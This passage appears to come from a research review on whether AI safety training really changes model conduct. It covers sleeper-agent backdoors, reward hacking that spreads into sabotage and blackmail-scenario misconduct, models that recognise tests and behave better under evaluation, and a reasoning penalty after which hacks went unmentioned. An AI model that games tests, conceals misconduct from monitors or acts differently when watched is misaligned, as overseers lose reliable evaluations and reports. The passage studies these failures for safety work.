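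*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that none of these methods reliably removed the planted behaviour. Vulnerabilities in the model's code rose as much as fivefold when the trigger was present, but otherwise the model behaved like a clean one. In some settings, adversarial training made the model better at recognising its exact trigger, so near misses no longer set off the behaviour and a tester who tried only those would have recorded an improvement.

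*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) treats this result as a lower bound on how hard deception is to remove. It argues that if safety training can't remove deception that researchers know about, it has less chance against deception that arises by itself. That doesn't follow, because safety training that never includes the trigger has nothing to correct, whereas a bad habit that shows up in ordinary use gives the trainers something to penalise. The result shows that a behaviour can survive training that appears to have worked, but it doesn't show that ordinary models contain such behaviours.

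*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can stop an agent from carrying out a planted attack without stopping it from recognising the trigger. It also cites research in which sufficiently aggressive fine-tuning weakened planted behaviours, so they aren't always permanent.

Other researchers look for the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on an open reconstruction of one of the sleeper agents. The method's top-ranked group of inputs closely resembled the real trigger, although none of them set off the behaviour. An investigator can use such a result to decide where to look, even when every output has been harmless.

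### Good behaviour in chat and bad behaviour in agents

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic described misconduct that nobody had deliberately trained into the models. They studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward without doing the task, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. Models that learned to do this in coding exercises also began to misbehave in other ways, such as cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging safety research. Ordinary safety training on chat-style conversations then made the models behave well in chat tests, but they continued to misbehave in agentic tasks.

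The average can be misleading. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of both chat and agentic situations, and training cuts the rate to 0.1% in chat but leaves it at 10% in agentic work. On a test that is 95% chat, the measured rate falls from 10% to 0.6%. For a customer who uses the model equally for both, it falls only to about 5%.

Models outside such experiments misbehave in agentic work too. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* listed case studies in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code and assisted fraud, among other things.

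In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the spread from reward hacking to wider misconduct in a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3. They altered the tests for 103 coding problems so that a correct program would fail, then rewarded the model for passing the tests. They scored misalignment as the average of ten measures, eight from conversations with an automated auditor and two from scenarios that tempted the model to commit blackmail or frame a colleague. The score rose as the model learned to hack, but didn't rise in runs where it never learned.

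Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable in this case prevented the wider misconduct, as it had at Anthropic. Another group tried this on other models and found no measurable benefit. Jose and Stastny wanted to see whether they could teach the model the same idea beforehand, so they first trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then showed this belief in every test of it. It approved of hacking when asked directly, applied the idea to related tasks, defended it in debate and judged its own hacks more leniently.

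After the model trained on the documents had learned to hack, however, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. The treatment had improved the surrogate but worsened the outcome, another case of the surrogate paradox. The documents had already raised misalignment in the blackmail scenario before the model learned to hack, but the difference between the two sets of runs remained when Jose and Stastny excluded that scenario.

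### When the model recognises the test

A treatment can also lower the measured rate of misconduct by making a model better at recognising tests. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained models to reason about a set of rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking an instruction, before acting (Schoen and colleagues, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, September 2025). In OpenAI's o3, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But after the training, the models also wrote more often in their reasoning that the situation might be a test.

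To see why this matters, let a be the share of test runs in which the model takes the situation for a test. Then

measured rate = a × p_test + (1 − a) × p_real,

where p_test is its rate of misconduct in those runs and p_real is its rate in the others. Suppose p_test is 1% and p_real is 20%. If the model recognises 30% of the runs as tests, the measured rate is 14.3%. If training raises that share to 90% and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 2.9%, while conduct in real use stays as bad as before.

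Schoen and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by adding or removing statements in the model's reasoning about being in a test, then letting the model continue. The model took covert actions less often when its reasoning included these statements than when it didn't. Recognising a test therefore affects the model's behaviour, and the researchers couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

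Test recognition needn't explain the whole drop. The measured rate is a weighted average of p_test and p_real, so recognition alone can never push it below the lower of the two. In the invented example, a measured rate of 0.4% would mean the training had also changed the model's behaviour, at least in situations it took for tests.

Editing the reasoning can address only what the model writes down. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked inside six open models for signs that they recognise tests. They built a probe from the average difference in activations between paired prompts, using 16 pairs in which one prompt announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. Given one real conversation and one test question, the probe at the best layer correctly told them apart more than 70% of the time in every model.

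The models rarely mentioned being tested. Another language model read 3,000 answers from each model and found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of them. The prompts that the probe scored as most test-like weren't reliably the ones on which a model mentioned a test. The rank correlation between the two stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for a probe using a random direction.

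The probe may partly detect simpler differences in subject and style between benchmark questions and ordinary conversations. But when Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations of some of the models towards the test side, the models mentioned being tested more often, so the direction has some connection with what they write. At the least, a model's silence about being tested is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. Heidari and colleagues also describe an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often.

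### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, so the reasoning too serves as a proxy for behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but solution features typical of hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks with no mention in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

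If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

The total number of hacks had risen by a quarter, but counting only those the model mentioned would have shown a fall of about a tenth. A count of the words would have suggested a much bigger improvement.

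In a comparable run without the accidental penalty, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning hacking, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra hacking, because models often learn to hack more as training goes on.

All these failures arise because training can reward only what the grader observes. A model that behaves better everywhere gets the same reward as one that behaves better only where it is graded, so the reward can't favour the outcome developers want. Chat training didn't change agentic behaviour because it included none, and a model could avoid the penalty on its reasoning by changing only the reasoning. Training against J-Access had the same weakness.

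The effect doesn't depend on a badly chosen penalty. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) rewarded models simply for completing tasks. After training, the models did more verified work when they had full permission to act, but broke the rules for profit more often when their permission was restricted. Testing them only with full permission would have shown the improvement and missed the rule-breaking.

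### Evidence that training can change conduct broadly

A model's behaviour can also improve in situations its training didn't cover. Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of the data in a realistic training run with conversations that rewarded 15 traits, such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. Compared with a model given the same amount of ordinary training, the resulting model did better on 44 of 53 independently built tests and scored an average of 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. It improved by a statistically significant amount on 30 tests and declined significantly on three.

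In a stricter version, the extra conversations were all about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On coding tasks that could only be passed by cheating, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400 out of a possible 1. It still hacked often, but conversations about health can't have taught it a trick for those coding tasks, so something more general must have changed.

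These results are impressive, but a model that had become better at recognising tests of good behaviour could improve on many of them at once. Jagadeesh and colleagues also fine-tuned both models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, and the treated model's scores fell less. This is harder to explain by test recognition alone, though the researchers say more work is needed to find the source of the effect.

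A more direct approach is to erase the internal difference between good and bad behaviour. Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, did this for toxic language with a method called REPO. Each training example has a prompt, a harmless continuation and a toxic one. A small classifier reads the model's activations at every token and tries to tell which continuation they come from, while the model trains to defeat it:

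L = α L_retain − (1 − α) L_classifier.

L_retain keeps the model's predictions on harmless text close to the original model's, L_classifier is the classifier's error, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Because of the minus sign, raising the classifier's error lowers the model's loss. If toxic and harmless text produced identical activations just before the output, the model would have to continue both in the same way.

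Sepahvand and colleagues then fine-tuned the treated models on ten toxic examples. The table gives toxicity scores from an automated tool before and after this attack, on prompts from outside the treatment data. Before treatment, GPT-2 Medium scored 0.513 and Gemma 2B scored 0.486. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a standard method that makes preferred text more likely than rejected text.

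| Treatment | GPT-2 Medium, before → after | Gemma 2B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| REPO | 0.206 → 0.294 | 0.215 → 0.257 |
| DPO | 0.224 → 0.357 | 0.244 → 0.304 |
| NPO | 0.230 → 0.377 | 0.439 → 0.461 |
| RMU | 0.363 → 0.463 | 0.356 → 0.579 |
| Circuit breaking | 0.332 → 0.678 | 0.412 → 0.402 |

REPO and DPO looked almost equally good in GPT-2 before the attack. Afterwards, the REPO model had regained 29% of the toxicity it had lost and the DPO model 46%. In Gemma, the figures were 15% and 25%. Fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless examples, which can restore knowledge after some unlearning methods, raised the toxicity of the REPO models by only 0.001.

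REPO therefore did more than hide the behaviour from one test. It was trained against a classifier, but the measures that show this weren't the ones used in training. However, ten examples make a mild attack, and both models are small and old. After the attack, the circuit-breaking version of GPT-2 was also more toxic than the untreated model, so the ten examples must have taught it some toxicity as well as restoring what it had lost. Any fluent model can probably learn to be rude quickly. To separate new learning from recovery, researchers would need to give the same ten examples to a comparable model that had never been toxic.

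### Telling a real change from a local one

Testing in new situations helps only if they differ from training in the right way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) recalls a game-playing program that was rewarded in training for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right. Testing it on new levels, however many, could reveal the mistake only if at least one of them had the coin somewhere else.

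In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a charter of fair principles, then had them choose ships for a fictional trading company. The researchers fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the pursuit of profit led to the same choice, and tested them on cases where the two conflicted. One model followed the charter in 90% of these cases. When 164 of the fine-tuning examples favoured profit over the charter, it did so in only 13%.

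In chat, the two models knew the charter equally well and were about equally likely to say they preferred following rules to making money. Baines and colleagues compare this with a version of Claude Opus that other researchers had trained to seek reward. That model took destructive actions to get reward but looked normal in chat tests.

The models also diverged as following the charter meant giving up more. The first model kept following it, while the second did so less and less often. A tester who tried only small sacrifices would have underestimated the difference. This suggests measuring a disposition at several levels of pressure, much as a relearning test measures knowledge after different amounts of training.

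Researchers can also check whether the disposition survives further training. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of the OpenAI model discussed earlier, to follow a short constitution that included a rule against helping people do harm. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests written in a particular form. After 60 steps, the models trained on the constitution gave harmful answers to 60% of new requests in that form, compared with 82% for the original model after the same training. After 120 steps, there was little difference.

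The treatment seems to have delayed the harmful answers, but a model trained on a constitution without the rule against harm resisted about as well. The delay therefore wasn't due to the rule, though without this control it would have looked like evidence that the model had adopted the rule. A change in the written reasoning did survive. The treated models argued that their rules didn't apply to the request before 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model.

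Other dispositions last better through later training. After reward-hacking training on coding tasks, the models with a constitution still hacked less than the original on short writing tasks. Khursheed and colleagues also report that the effect of OpenAI and Apollo Research's anti-scheming training weakened only slightly when the models were trained further in other abilities. *ClawSafety* (2026) cites a similar result by Plaut, who found that the effect of safety training in agents persisted through later training to be helpful.

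The difference probably depends on whether the later training works against the disposition. Rewarding a model for cheating encourages deception, while training it in mathematics does little to encourage it. A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can look for such rewards and remove them, although the coding exercises at Anthropic show how easily one can be included by accident. Once the weights are public, anyone can choose a reward that opposes the disposition and keep training until the model loses it.
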